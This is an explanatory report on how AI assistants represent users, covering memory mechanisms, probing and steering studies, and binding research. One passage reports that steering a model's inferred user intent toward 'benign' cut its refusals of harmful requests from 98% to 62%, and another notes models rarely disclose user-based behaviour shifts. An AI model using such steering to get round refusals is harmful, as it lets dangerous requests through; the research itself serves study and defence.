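# How AI assistants represent a particular user: within one conversation and across conversations

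## Where an assistant can keep information about a user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude adjust their replies to the person using them. An assistant may explain a blood test one way to a nurse and another way to a worried parent, and it may bring up a preference the user mentioned weeks ago. The assistant's user model is whatever in the system carries information about the user and affects the reply.

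An assistant can have a user model in two main ways. It can infer the user afresh from the text of the current session (one conversation, from an empty chat to its end), or the software around it can supply notes saved from earlier sessions. Researchers have tried other methods, such as storing a user as a vector or as a small set of extra weights. It is hard to tell from a reply which method was used, because any of them can produce a reply that fits the user.

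### What stays fixed when a user talks to a model

The core of an assistant is a large language model, a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Those probabilities depend on the text and on the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer freezes the weights when training ends, and talking to the assistant does not change them, so the same model answers a user's first message and her thousandth unless the developer has swapped in a new version.

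*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such a model as a mathematical function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, where $p$ is the whole prompt and $a$ is the answer. A call to the function changes no parameters, so nothing from it is left over for the next call. *LiveMem* (2026) has a slightly finer version of the same idea:

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid C_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token, $\theta$ are the weights, and $C_t$ is the network's representation of the text in its context window, meaning the text it can use to produce that token. The formula has no separate term for what the user said last week, so that information can affect the next token only through $\theta$ or $C_t$.

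A chat stays coherent from one message to the next because the app resends the whole conversation each time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless" and that they can build a conversation by adding the earlier messages to each new request. Anthropic, which makes Claude, similarly says in the manual for its coding tool that the model "doesn't remember anything between requests."

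Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* includes two example requests. The first contains only a greeting and uses 12 input tokens. The second contains the greeting, a reply and a new question, and it uses 30 because the developer sends the earlier messages again along with the new one. The developer wrote the reply by hand, which Anthropic allows. The network continues from that reply and has no record of its own earlier output that could contradict it.

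Both companies can also store the transcript on their servers, so that the developer sends only the newest message. This changes where the transcript is kept but does not change the neural network. When responses are chained in this way, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input on every turn.

According to Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, "stateless" means only that the model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The product around the model can still store a lot of information. Lin describes two opposite errors. Some people think the assistant learns from every chat, and others think it produces each reply in isolation.

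Chats can also affect a model's weights more slowly, through later training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic lets users choose whether to allow training on their chats. If they agree, it uses only new or resumed chats and keeps the data for five years (Anthropic, 2025). A remark made today might therefore help shape a later model, but that model has the same weights for every user, and the remark would be a tiny part of its training text. Models do reproduce some of their training text word for word, so a later model could retain an unusual fact about a named person. However, it wouldn't mention that fact just because the person had opened a chat.

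### Five places

Apart from the weights, information about a user can be in the context window, the activations, the KV cache or the memory store. The network uses the first three whenever it computes a reply.

The text goes into the context window, which Anthropic compares to working memory. Anthropic counts the reply itself as part of the window. Current flagship Claude models can take up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The user writes only some of this text. Software puts instructions and other material before her first message, and she may never see them. If the conversation outgrows the window, the app has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) points out that plain truncation removes text by position, regardless of relevance,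 so a long chat can lose a remark about an allergy as easily as one about the weather.

The network then turns each token into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, can carry information about the user that nobody stated outright, such as a likely age group, and researchers can train small classifiers called probes to detect it. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) starts from the fact that a frozen model discards its activations after every pass. In the paper's pilot study of one fairly small model, the version without added memory scored exactly zero on a recall test.

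The KV cache saves part of this computation so that the network need not recompute the whole conversation for each new word. For every token, it stores a "key", which later tokens use to find it, and a "value", which is what they take from it. The network's attention layers compute both. Providers often keep the cache after a reply is complete, which makes the next turn faster and cheaper. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, or an hour for a higher price. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on its newer models and for at most 24 hours. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* gives the longest lifetime. The company writes the cache to disk and clears it "within a few hours to a few days" after it falls out of use.

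A cache does not act as a memory of the user, even when it lasts for days. The provider can reuse an entry only when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, and any change in that text prevents reuse from that point on. A cached conversation therefore helps only with a request that already contains that conversation, so it saves processing but adds no information. By default, entries are not tied to one person, and two customers of the same business can share one if their requests open with the same instructions. OpenAI suggests that developers give each customer a separate key, partly because someone could otherwise submit guesses and learn from cache hits whether another customer had sent matching text.

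The remaining place is the memory store, a record about the user that the operator keeps outside the network between sessions, usually as text. *The Narrative Continuity Test* classes this as retrieval rather than retention, because software inserts the notes into the prompt and the network retains nothing. This describes the mechanism correctly, but the paper also calls the result a mere appearance of remembering. That is more debatable, since a person who relies on a paper diary to keep her appointments is in much the same position.

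| Place | How long it lasts | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer replaces the model | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public; nobody can simply look up one user there | The developer, by training |
| Context window | One session, or less if the chat outgrows the window | The operator; the user, except for hidden instructions and inserted notes | The user, by writing; the app, by inserting, cutting or summarizing |
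| Activations | The computation of one reply | Whoever runs the network, with tools such as probes | Whoever runs the network, directly; the user, only through the text |
| KV cache | Minutes to a few days | The provider, as numbers and not as text | In ordinary service nobody edits it; entries expire |
| Memory store | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | The operator; the user, as far as the product shows it | The operator's software; the user, where the product allows it |

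### Monday's remark and Friday's dinner

If a user tells her assistant on Monday that she has stopped eating meat, and on Friday she opens a new chat to ask for a dinner plan, she may expect a meatless one. To provide it without being told again, the assistant needs Monday's information to be kept somewhere it can be used in the new chat.

On Monday, the recipes leave out meat because her sentence is in the context window and the app sends it again with every turn. By the time she closes the chat, the activations are already gone, and the weights haven't changed. The KV cache will probably expire within a day. On DeepSeek's disks it might last until Friday, but it still wouldn't help. Friday's request may open with the same standing instructions as Monday's, but the words after them are different, so the match ends before it reaches her remark. With nothing else in the system, Friday's plan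 could easily include meat.

She could repeat herself, or go back to Monday's chat and ask there. Otherwise the information has to travel through a memory store, and that takes four steps:

1. During Monday's chat or after it, some process has to single out the remark as worth keeping and write it down.
2. It has to file the note under her account.
3. On Friday, software has to fetch the note and put it into the context window with her request.
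4. The network has to make use of the note when it computes the reply.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for assistants with long-term memory, give this arrangement a compact notation. The store for a user $u$ is a set of short statements, $\mathcal{M}_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$, one of which might be that the user is vegetarian. Her new question is $q$. The app joins the two into a prompt, and the model produces the reply $y$ from that:

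$$p = [\mathcal{M}_u \parallel q], \qquad y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

Only the store has the subscript $u$. The model $f_\theta$ is the same for every user, and only the text that the software gives it differs. Anthropic explains the same sequence to lay users with an example in which someone states a preference on Tuesday and a note about it goes into a new chat on Thursday, before the first message.

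Every step can fail. The process that writes the note may turn "has stopped eating meat" into "is vegetarian", although she still eats fish, or it may treat the remark as small talk and write nothing. On Friday, the software may fail to fetch the note, or the network may include chicken in the plan even with the note in its input.

Success is also hard to recognize, because a meatless plan on Friday could be luck or the result of something in Friday's message. The proper test is to compare Friday's replies with those she would have received if she had announced a new love of steak on Monday and then typed exactly the same words on Friday. If the replies would have been no different on average, Monday's remark had no influence on them, even if the plan suited her.

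### Describing a type and picking out a person

Suppose Friday's message mentions lentils and half a squash that she wants to use up. The model may well respond with a meatless plan, because in its training text people who wrote this sort of thing often ate no meat. The assistant then has a user model, perhaps a good one, but it describes a type of person. Anybody who sent the same text under the same conditions would get the same probabilities over replies, since these depend only on the prompt and the weights. More detail narrows the type. If she adds that she works nights, has twins and cannot stand coriander, it may become so narrow that only one living person fits, but it would still apply to anyone who did.

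A note under her account has a different kind of tie to her. If she goes back to eating meat in the spring, the note becomes false, and it is false about *her*. It does not turn into a true note about some other vegetarian. The description that the model inferred from the lentils has no such tie, and if she stops fitting it, it just describes other people. A record that can be wrong about a particular person is one that refers to that person. (An account is an imperfect stand-in for its owner, as anyone who shares a laptop knows.)

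In this report, a persistent handle is a record kept between sessions that picks out one person and lets the assistant use information about them without their having to repeat it. It has to meet four conditions.

1. It lasts between sessions. Activations fail here, however much they carry about the user while the network is running.
2. It picks out one person and not a type of person. Permanence alone does not achieve this. OpenAI lets developers keep a conversation as an object with a durable identifier, but what the identifier picks out is a conversation.
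3. It affects replies. By default OpenAI also saves the responses that developers request for 30 days, and a log like this has no effect on a later reply unless some software puts it back into the context window.
4. Someone can correct it as the person changes. If Monday's remark ever got into the weights through training, neither the user nor the developer could easily find it there and amend it in the spring.

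The four conditions allow the handle to be either inside or outside the network. The later sections test each mechanism against these conditions, beginning with the user model that forms in the activations during a conversation.

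## The user model that forms in activations during a conversation

If a user mentions having lentils and half a squash, and the assistant replies with a meatless meal plan, the network may have represented her as a vegetarian, or it may have matched recipes to the ingredients without representing anything about her. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at the activations.

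Asking the model about a user is easier than examining its activations, and it shows what the model can infer. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about people from essays they had written. But a direct question prompts the model to work out an answer, so this method doesn't show whether the model draws the same conclusions when someone only asks for help with dinner.

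### Probes and steering

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations carry the user's age group. She can train a probe to read it:

1. She collects conversations and labels each one with the user's age group.
2. She runs each conversation through the frozen network and records the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token before the reply. This gives her a list of several thousand numbers, $h$.
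3. She trains a small classifier to predict the label from $h$. A linear probe gives each age group $a$ a score, $w_a \cdot h + b_a$, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and picks the group with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights $w_a$ and the constants $b_a$ and leaves the network alone.
4. She tests the probe on conversations that played no part in its training.

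If the probe does well in the last step, an outsider can read the age group from the activations, but the network itself may not use that information.

Steering tests for use. The researcher looks for a direction in the activations that separates two groups, for instance by subtracting the average activations for younger users from the average for older ones. She adds this vector, $v$, to the activations during a new conversation and lets the network finish its reply:

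$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of her push. The text has not changed, so any systematic change in the reply must come from the push. If the reply to a question about savings now mentions pensions instead of student loans, the network responds to that direction roughly as it would to an older user. But a big enough push in any direction will disturb a reply, so she also has to try random vectors of the same length and vectors for unrelated attributes as controls.

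### The dashboard of 2024

Chen, Wu and colleagues used both methods in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), which later researchers have built on and disputed. They studied how Llama-2-Chat-13B, Meta's openly available chat model, represents a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To get labeled conversations, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute. They released between 2,900 and 4,500 of these conversations per attribute.

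The team trained two kinds of linear probe. Reading probes use the activations after an added prompt that asks the model about the user, and they classified 94% to 98% of the test conversations correctly. Control probes use the activations at the end of the user's own message, and they classified 91% to 96% correctly. The control probes are closer to ordinary use because ordinary chats don't include the added prompt. The team also steered the model along the control probes' directions, which changed its replies. The dashboard showed the readings next to the chat, so users could see and change what the system had inferred about them.

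The published figures don't include what a much simpler method would have scored on the same conversations. Without that comparison, even a score of 98% can't count as evidence that the network builds a model of its user.

### How far the wording alone gets

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, supplied the comparison by training an ordinary text classifier on the released conversations. The classifier counts single words, pairs of words and runs of two to four characters, and gives more weight to the rarer ones. It uses no language model or activations.

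| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Each reading probe falls within the margin of error of the wording score, and each control probe falls below it. When Garg kept only the user's turns, the classifier still scored 0.91 to 0.98, so the clues are in what the role-played user writes.

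To put such comparisons on one scale, Garg treats the wording score as a floor and asks how much of the remaining room a probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, which Garg sets at 1 here. For gender, the wording classifier scores 0.08 below the ceiling and the reading probe scores 0.02 above the classifier, so $U$ is about a quarter. For education, $U$ is negative. With so little room below the ceiling, a difference of a point or two changes $U$ a lot, so Garg relies on the raw scores for this dataset.

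The network's only source of information about the user is the text, but these texts reveal the user's attributes so plainly that a probe could score well even if the activations did little more than encode the words. Some of the clues are unrelated to the attribute. A classifier trained on the wording of GPT-3.5's conversations drops to between 0.76 and 0.90 when tested on Llama-2-Chat's, so part of what it had learned was how GPT-3.5 imitates a teenager or a professor.

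Garg concludes only that the published accuracies "cannot establish a user model, not that the model lacks one." The people who wrote the role-play instructions wanted the attribute to show in the conversations, and it does, so a better test needs conversations whose wording doesn't reveal it. As an example of what a convincing result would look like, Garg's paper cites research on whether networks represent truth. Probes trained to tell true from false statements about the sizes of numbers also worked on statements about Spanish vocabulary, with 97% accuracy, while a wording classifier performed at chance after the same change of subject.

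Steering avoids part of the objection. When the text stays fixed and the reply changes, the wording can't explain the change, so Chen and colleagues' network must respond to the directions their probes found. Garg does not dispute this, and describes the baseline as a complement to causal tests, not a substitute for them. The team steered with the four control probes, all of which score worse than a word count, which shows that a probe's accuracy has little to do with steering.

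But steering shows how the network responds when researchers edit its activations. The network may respond to an "older user" vector without ever producing one by itself when a 70-year-old asks about savings. The vector might also represent something associated with age, such as formal phrasing or talk of grandchildren, that changes the reply in much the same way as a conclusion about age would. To address both problems, researchers have to show that the property they read from the activations matches what the model does in unedited conversations, and that changing it has a larger and more specific effect than other edits of the same size. Two later studies attempt this.

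### What the replies give away

Labels for the user's true attributes cause another difficulty. If the user is a woman and the model treats her as a man, a probe that correctly reports "man" gets marked wrong. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, therefore define their target by what the model does. They call it a revealed belief: what a model's replies show it assumes about the user, whatever it says when asked. ("Belief" is shorthand for a pattern in the replies. Nothing in the method requires the model to have beliefs as people do.)

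To find it, they extend a conversation with questions whose answers depend on the attribute. If the model assumes that the user lives in Japan, a question about where to renew a driver's license may get her an address in Tokyo. The researchers sample $N$ replies and have a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge which value of the attribute each reply assumes. The judge picks from a list that includes "none of the above", and it sees the list in $m$ different orders. The average is

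$$p(a) = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{ij}(a)$$

where $p_{ij}(a)$ is the judge's probability for value $a$, given reply $i$ and order $j$. The value with the highest average is the revealed belief.

The team used this measure to build a large training set, SynthSys, which covers 80 attributes, from gender to how often someone exercises. Each example pairs a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's first message) with a question. For example, one system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the question is how many calories to eat per day. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the reply assumed the intended value, and did so more strongly than replies to the question alone. They kept 78,964 of 399,232 examples for the smaller of their two models, Llama-3.1-8B, and 109,514 of 421,632 for the 70-billion-weight version.

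They then trained a decoder on the remaining examples. The decoder is a copy of the same Llama model with a small set of extra trained weights. It takes in activations where text would normally go and answers questions about them in ordinary language, such as which nationality the model has inferred for the user. A linear probe must be trained separately for each attribute, but the decoder could also answer questions about attributes left out of its training, including gender and age group.

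On the SynthSys examples, the decoder sees only the activations over the user's question, not those over the system prompt. This matters for Garg's objection because the calorie question contains no information about exercise habits, so a classifier that read only its words could not detect them. If the decoder can still tell how often the user exercises, the network must have carried that information forward from the system prompt to the activations over the question, though it hasn't inferred anything that the text left unstated.

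Real conversations were harder to decode. The PRISM dataset contains chats between AI models and people who also filled in a survey about themselves. In these chats, the decoder for the 8-billion-weight model matched the user's stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. Neither figure is far above guessing between "man" and "woman". The decoder matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true gender did. A readout of the user model should match the model's assumptions more closely than the facts, as the decoder did here.

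The 73% figure covers only PRISM chats in which the model assumed the same gender when asked for a short Wikipedia-style biography of the user and, separately, for an obituary. The team needed this filter to get a stable revealed belief. They found no test prompts that worked for other attributes or for the larger model, because the prompts themselves biased the result. They compared the decoder with linear probes and direct questions, but not with a wording-only classifier like Garg's. For the larger model, they could check the decoder only against users' stated gender. It was right 47% of the time, compared with 26% for free-form direct questions and 6% for multiple-choice ones.

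Choi and colleagues also tested whether editing the activations would change the network's replies. They took the activations for a short self-description and changed them in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, for example Lebanon instead of Switzerland. Then they put the edited activations back into the network and looked at its replies. One version of the decoder reads a single middle layer and another reads all of them. The two were about equally accurate, but edits made with the single-layer version had little effect on the replies, while edits made with the all-layer version usually moved them to the target. Evidently, a decoder can read activations accurately without being useful for changing the replies.

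In the last test, the researchers steered the model without the decoder, using individual neurons that affect which country the replies assume. They found 14 such neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they turned up a country's neurons, both the replies and the decoder's answers shifted toward that country, although the decoder's training had included no such edits. This is the best evidence in the study that the decoder reads something the network uses. It comes from self-descriptions that other AI models wrote to fit a stereotype, such as someone who can't start the day without kimchi stew. The team tested only reading, not steering, on the real PRISM conversations.

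### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, start from natural conversations and train the reading and the steering together. They use two frozen copies of one model, which they call teacher and student. The teacher sees a conversation. The student sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, for instance about her income level, and on its own it could only guess. The method passes the student a compressed version of the teacher's activations:

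$$v = A\,h_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad h'_{\text{student}} = h_{\text{student}} + B\,v$$

The matrix $A$ shrinks the teacher's activations at the last token to 128 numbers, a thirty-second of their original length, and $B$ writes those numbers into the student's activations. Only $A$ and $B$ change in training. The target is the answer distribution $b$ that the model gives when it has both the conversation and the question, and the training minimizes the distance between this and the student's distribution $\hat{b}$:

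$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \hat{b})$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. The student is not given the conversation, so any information that makes its predictions better than a guess must have come through the 128 numbers.

The team trained the method on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Their data were about 27,000 real chats from WildChat and 31,000 adversarial prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Of the 13 attributes they chose, five are demographic and the rest cover things like the user's intent, mood and trust in AI. Linear probes on the 128 numbers did almost as well as probes on the full activations, scoring within 4% of them.

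Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction in the 128 numbers flipped 78% of its answers about the user. The same method applied to the raw activations flipped 21%, and a random vector of the same length flipped 13%. The advantage shrank to 23 points on OLMo-3-7B and 13 points on Qwen3-8B, where random vectors flipped 27% of the answers. On the Llama model, steering one attribute also flipped answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average.

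These flips are in multiple-choice answers, the format the method was trained on. They show that the 128 numbers control the model's answers to questions about the user. Choi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since these answers can differ from the assumptions in a model's other replies. Holmov and colleagues give a few examples of changes in free text, such as a different protagonist in a story, but they did not count these changes as systematically as the flips.

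Their strongest test measured refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests. When the researchers shifted the model's representation of the user's intent from "adversarial" toward "benign", without changing the requests, it refused 62%. Random vectors of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did shifting the representation of the user's gender. The representation of intent, which was read from ordinary activations, therefore affects more than quiz answers, and the effect is specific to it.

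Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends partly on how the model represents the user. That is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. The main sign that a user means harm is usually the harmful request itself, so the "intent" direction may reflect a judgment about the request as much as one about the person. The team also found that the directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and interaction style almost coincide, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical). The researchers defined these as four attributes, but the model seems to have one broad scale from hostile to friendly.

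The study also bears on Garg's complaint about role-played data. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on conversations with planted cues about the user. Holmov and colleagues built probes in the same style, which scored 0.98 to 0.99 on other texts with planted cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72 on natural conversations and 0.52 to 0.72 on the planted cues. These probes had an advantage on the natural test because they were trained on the same sort of data. Still, the scores of the probes trained on planted cues fell by more than half, which suggests that those probes had mostly learned to recognize the cues.

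### A name the network registers and ignores

Even if a probe found "vegetarian" in the activations over the lentil message, that representation might have had no effect on the recipe. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) reports such a case. The study examined whether signs of a writer's gender change the replies to requests for help with workplace writing. One sign was the name the user signed off with. The name's gender left traces in the activations, in nearly the same places as gender-associated wording, but the names had no effect on the replies.

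The wording affected the replies. The researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. The first used hedges, tag questions, words like "we" and "our", and expressive adjectives, all of which sociolinguists have found to be more common in women's English. The second avoided them. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites still asked for the same thing as the original. Across four language models, the first version tended to get plainer replies with shorter words than the second, and GPT-4's replies to it were also less formal.

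To check whether the models were simply copying the style of the request, Van Koevering and Field tested GPT-4 and found that the request's complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in the reply's complexity, and usually far less. Politeness didn't carry over at all, although the first version of the requests contained many times more of it.

The paper suggests that the models may be inferring gender from wording, but its own result with names makes this less plausible. If inferred gender were leading the models to use shorter words in their replies, a name like Susan or Robert at the end of the request should have some effect too. A name may be too weak a cue, but the simpler reading is that the phrasing itself affects the replies, and gender appears in the activations because it correlates with the phrasing in the training text. The link between the activations and the replies is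 also weak, because the paper's standard model for replies is GPT-4, whose activations are not public, while its analysis of activations uses the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

A probe might detect gender from either cue. Only one of them would affect the user's email, and a researcher couldn't tell from the probe's score alone which cue it had used.

### How the inferred user shifts during a chat

At the start of a session, the network has no text from the user, but its replies already reflect assumptions about her. Holmov and colleagues averaged the 128 numbers over all their conversations and interpreted the result as a default user. In all three models, this user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, in a neutral mood and well-meaning, though only the last trait came out with high confidence. Choi and colleagues note that models tend to default to the United States when nothing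 in the text points to a country. The European and United States defaults don't fit together well, probably because Holmov's team averaged over real chats while Choi's team examined the assumptions in replies to bare questions.

Each message adds evidence about the user. The network computes activations for the new words, which can draw on everything before them, and leaves the activations for earlier words unchanged. A chat therefore has a separate estimate of the user at each token, with more text available to later ones, rather than a single estimate that gets updated.

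Small cues can greatly change the model's picture of the user. In Choi and colleagues' example, a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks about the exchange rate with the dollar gets the rate for the euro. If she had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing, she would have got the rate for the yen. The inference is useful if she is French, but wrong if she is a teacher in Ohio preparing a lesson on Paris. Choi and colleagues also kept a message about feeling anxious when shopping for clothes in person as an example of text that reveals the user is a woman, because the model's answers treated it that way, though many men could have written it.

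The question a researcher uses to measure a model's assumption about the user's gender can change that assumption. When Choi and colleagues asked the Llama-3.1 models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of what the real conversation before it contained. The word "story" apparently had more influence than the rest of the chat. A user's next request could have the same effect without anyone noticing, so the model may assume a different gender from one reply to the next.

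A harder case is a real change of user, for example when a father hands his laptop to his daughter halfway through a chat. Only what she writes signals the switch, and all of his messages remain in the context window as evidence about the person typing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* examines this case using the user's age group, looking at whether the model detects the change and how quickly its replies adjust. Little other research covers how an inferred user develops over a long conversation. Choi and colleagues took one reading per conversation, and Holmov and colleagues list longer interactions among their open questions.

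Almost all of this work also uses small open models, because outsiders can't read the activations of commercial ones. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (2026), by Zhong and colleagues at Transluce, is the exception that Holmov and colleagues cite, and it studied behavior, not activations. It found that leading models behave differently depending on who they infer the user to be, and rarely mention it. That makes it likely that the large assistants also have user models of this sort, but not that those user models take the same form internally.

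### The four conditions

Activations don't outlast the session, so they fail the first condition for a persistent handle, and on Friday the network starts again from the default user. Holmov and colleagues suggest that their 128 numbers could be kept as an editable memory, but that memory would be stored outside the network. A later section covers vectors stored this way.

The user model in the activations also does not identify one person. "Female", "university-educated" and "middle-income" each apply to many millions of people. All 13 attributes together allow about 2.8 million combinations. If the world's population were spread evenly over them, nearly 3,000 people would share each one, and the common combinations would actually have far more. Some attributes, such as mood, describe the user only for the moment. The 128 numbers themselves could well be different for every conversation,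 but then they would identify the conversation and not the person, since the same woman would get different numbers on Monday and on Friday.

The evidence is better for the third condition, influence on replies. The edits to country in Choi and colleagues' study and to intent in Holmov and colleagues' changed what the models wrote. The sign-off names show that influence has to be tested for each attribute.

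Corrections to the user model last only for the session. If the model represents the teacher in Ohio as French, she can say where she lives, and the model can use that statement for the rest of the chat. Someone with access to the activations could steer them instead. Neither correction changes the weights, so if she mentions the Eiffel Tower in a new chat next week, the model may well represent her as French again and give her the exchange rate for the euro.

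## How statements about the user are looked up in context, and what is lost when it ends

If a user writes "My dog's name is Pepper" and asks for the dog's name ten messages later, the network uses attention to find the name in the text and doesn't have to infer it. Each attention layer contains several units, called heads, that work in parallel. At every token, a head computes a "query", compares it with the "keys" of the earlier tokens, and takes most of its information from the "values" of the tokens whose keys match best. The query depends on the current words, so a question about the dog and a question about dinner draw on different parts of the conversation.

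When a chat mentions several people, the network has to find the relevant words and also connect each fact with the right person. Suppose the user is vegetarian and her son is allergic to nuts. If the network mixes up who each fact is about, it may plan the wrong meal for both.

### Keeping two people's facts apart

Researchers call this the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it mainly in LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta. They gave the model short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in.

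Their hypothesis is that the network adds a label, called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. Alice and France share one label, and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the network finds the country with Bob's label. In symbols, the activations at a person's name and at a country are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $e$ is the person, $a$ is the country and $k$ is the number of the pair. The $f$ vectors represent the content and the $b$ vectors are the labels.

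If this is right, it should be possible to swap the labels without changing the content. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the second label and the first, added it to the activations for France and subtracted it from those for Thailand. With the text unchanged, the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 on the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 on the second. Swapping the labels on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 0.97, because the labels matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

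The labels also seem fairly general. Labels from a task about fruit gave 0.80 accuracy on the task about capitals, compared with 0.88 for labels from the capitals task itself and 0.33 for guessing. But the clear results come from names and countries that are one token long. Labels from a task with longer attributes reached only 0.47, and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

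### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets from the word "Bob" in a question to the right word earlier in the text. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

In this mechanism, called a lookback, the network stores an address beside information that may be needed later (the payload) while processing the story. When it reaches the question, it forms a pointer that matches the address, and attention uses the match to bring the payload forward. In these stories, the network builds the pointers and addresses from markers of order, such as "first character" or "second drink".

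The evidence comes from patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two texts and saves the activations from one run at a chosen token and layer. She puts them into the other run at the corresponding place and lets the model finish. If the answer changes, those activations contained something that the answer depends on.

In one experiment, the correct answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the correct answer to another story was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the network's activations at the last token before the answer from the other story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the network had already retrieved the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in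 the original. The copied activations therefore carried something like "the first drink", which the network applied to the original story.

This is strong evidence for a pointer, because a general disruption would be unlikely to produce "beer" so consistently. But the stories were short and followed a template, and the team used only cases that the model had answered correctly.

Lookup by position works less well in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine language models on lists of facts like "Ann loves pie". In a small Gemma model given 20 such facts, lookup by position worked at the start and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The language models also used two other routes, one that searches for the fact containing the word in the question and one that points directly at the answer word. A mathematical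 model with all three routes predicted the language models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

When the researchers patched in a position from the middle of the list, many of the answers came from nearby entries. If a user lists what a dozen relatives like to eat, an assistant asked about someone in the middle might therefore give the preference of a relative listed nearby, although the study did not test such chats.

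Facts can also change during a chat. If the user says she lives in Leeds and later says she has moved to York, both statements stay in the context window, and the network has to use the later one. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studied a simple version of this problem, in which objects are moved between boxes. Of the 672 attention heads in one model, 38 were enough to recover most of its ability to follow the changes. Some of these heads direct attention toward the updated pairing. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) likewise found a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, that retrieve the right attribute. Removing them from an 8-billion-weight Llama model reduced its accuracy much more than removing random heads did.

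### Pepper and the dog

These experiments used invented characters. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) includes a small patching experiment on facts a user might state about herself. The prompt was "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", and the reply already began with "Your dog's name is". A second prompt was identical except that the dog's name was Rocky.

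Jumle took activations from the Pepper run and put them into the Rocky run, at one token and in either one layer or five neighboring layers. Let $d$ be the network's score for "Pepper" as the next word minus its score for "Rocky". The result is then the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers:

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{Rocky}}}{d_{\text{Pepper}} - d_{\text{Rocky}}}$$

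Patching the position of the name recovered 1.00 until the late layers, while patching the word "dog" in the question recovered 0.00 at every layer.

The 1.00 is partly unsurprising, because replacing the activations for "Rocky" in the first layers is almost the same as retyping the word. The patch's success so late in the network is more informative. If the network had copied the name to other words early on, a late patch at the original position would not have changed the answer.

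The zero result matters more. The network has already read the name by the time it processes "dog" in the question, but it evidently had not stored the name there. The word may still carry a pointer to where the name appears, as Jumle notes. This experiment could not detect one, because the name is in the same place in both prompts and the pointer would therefore be the same.

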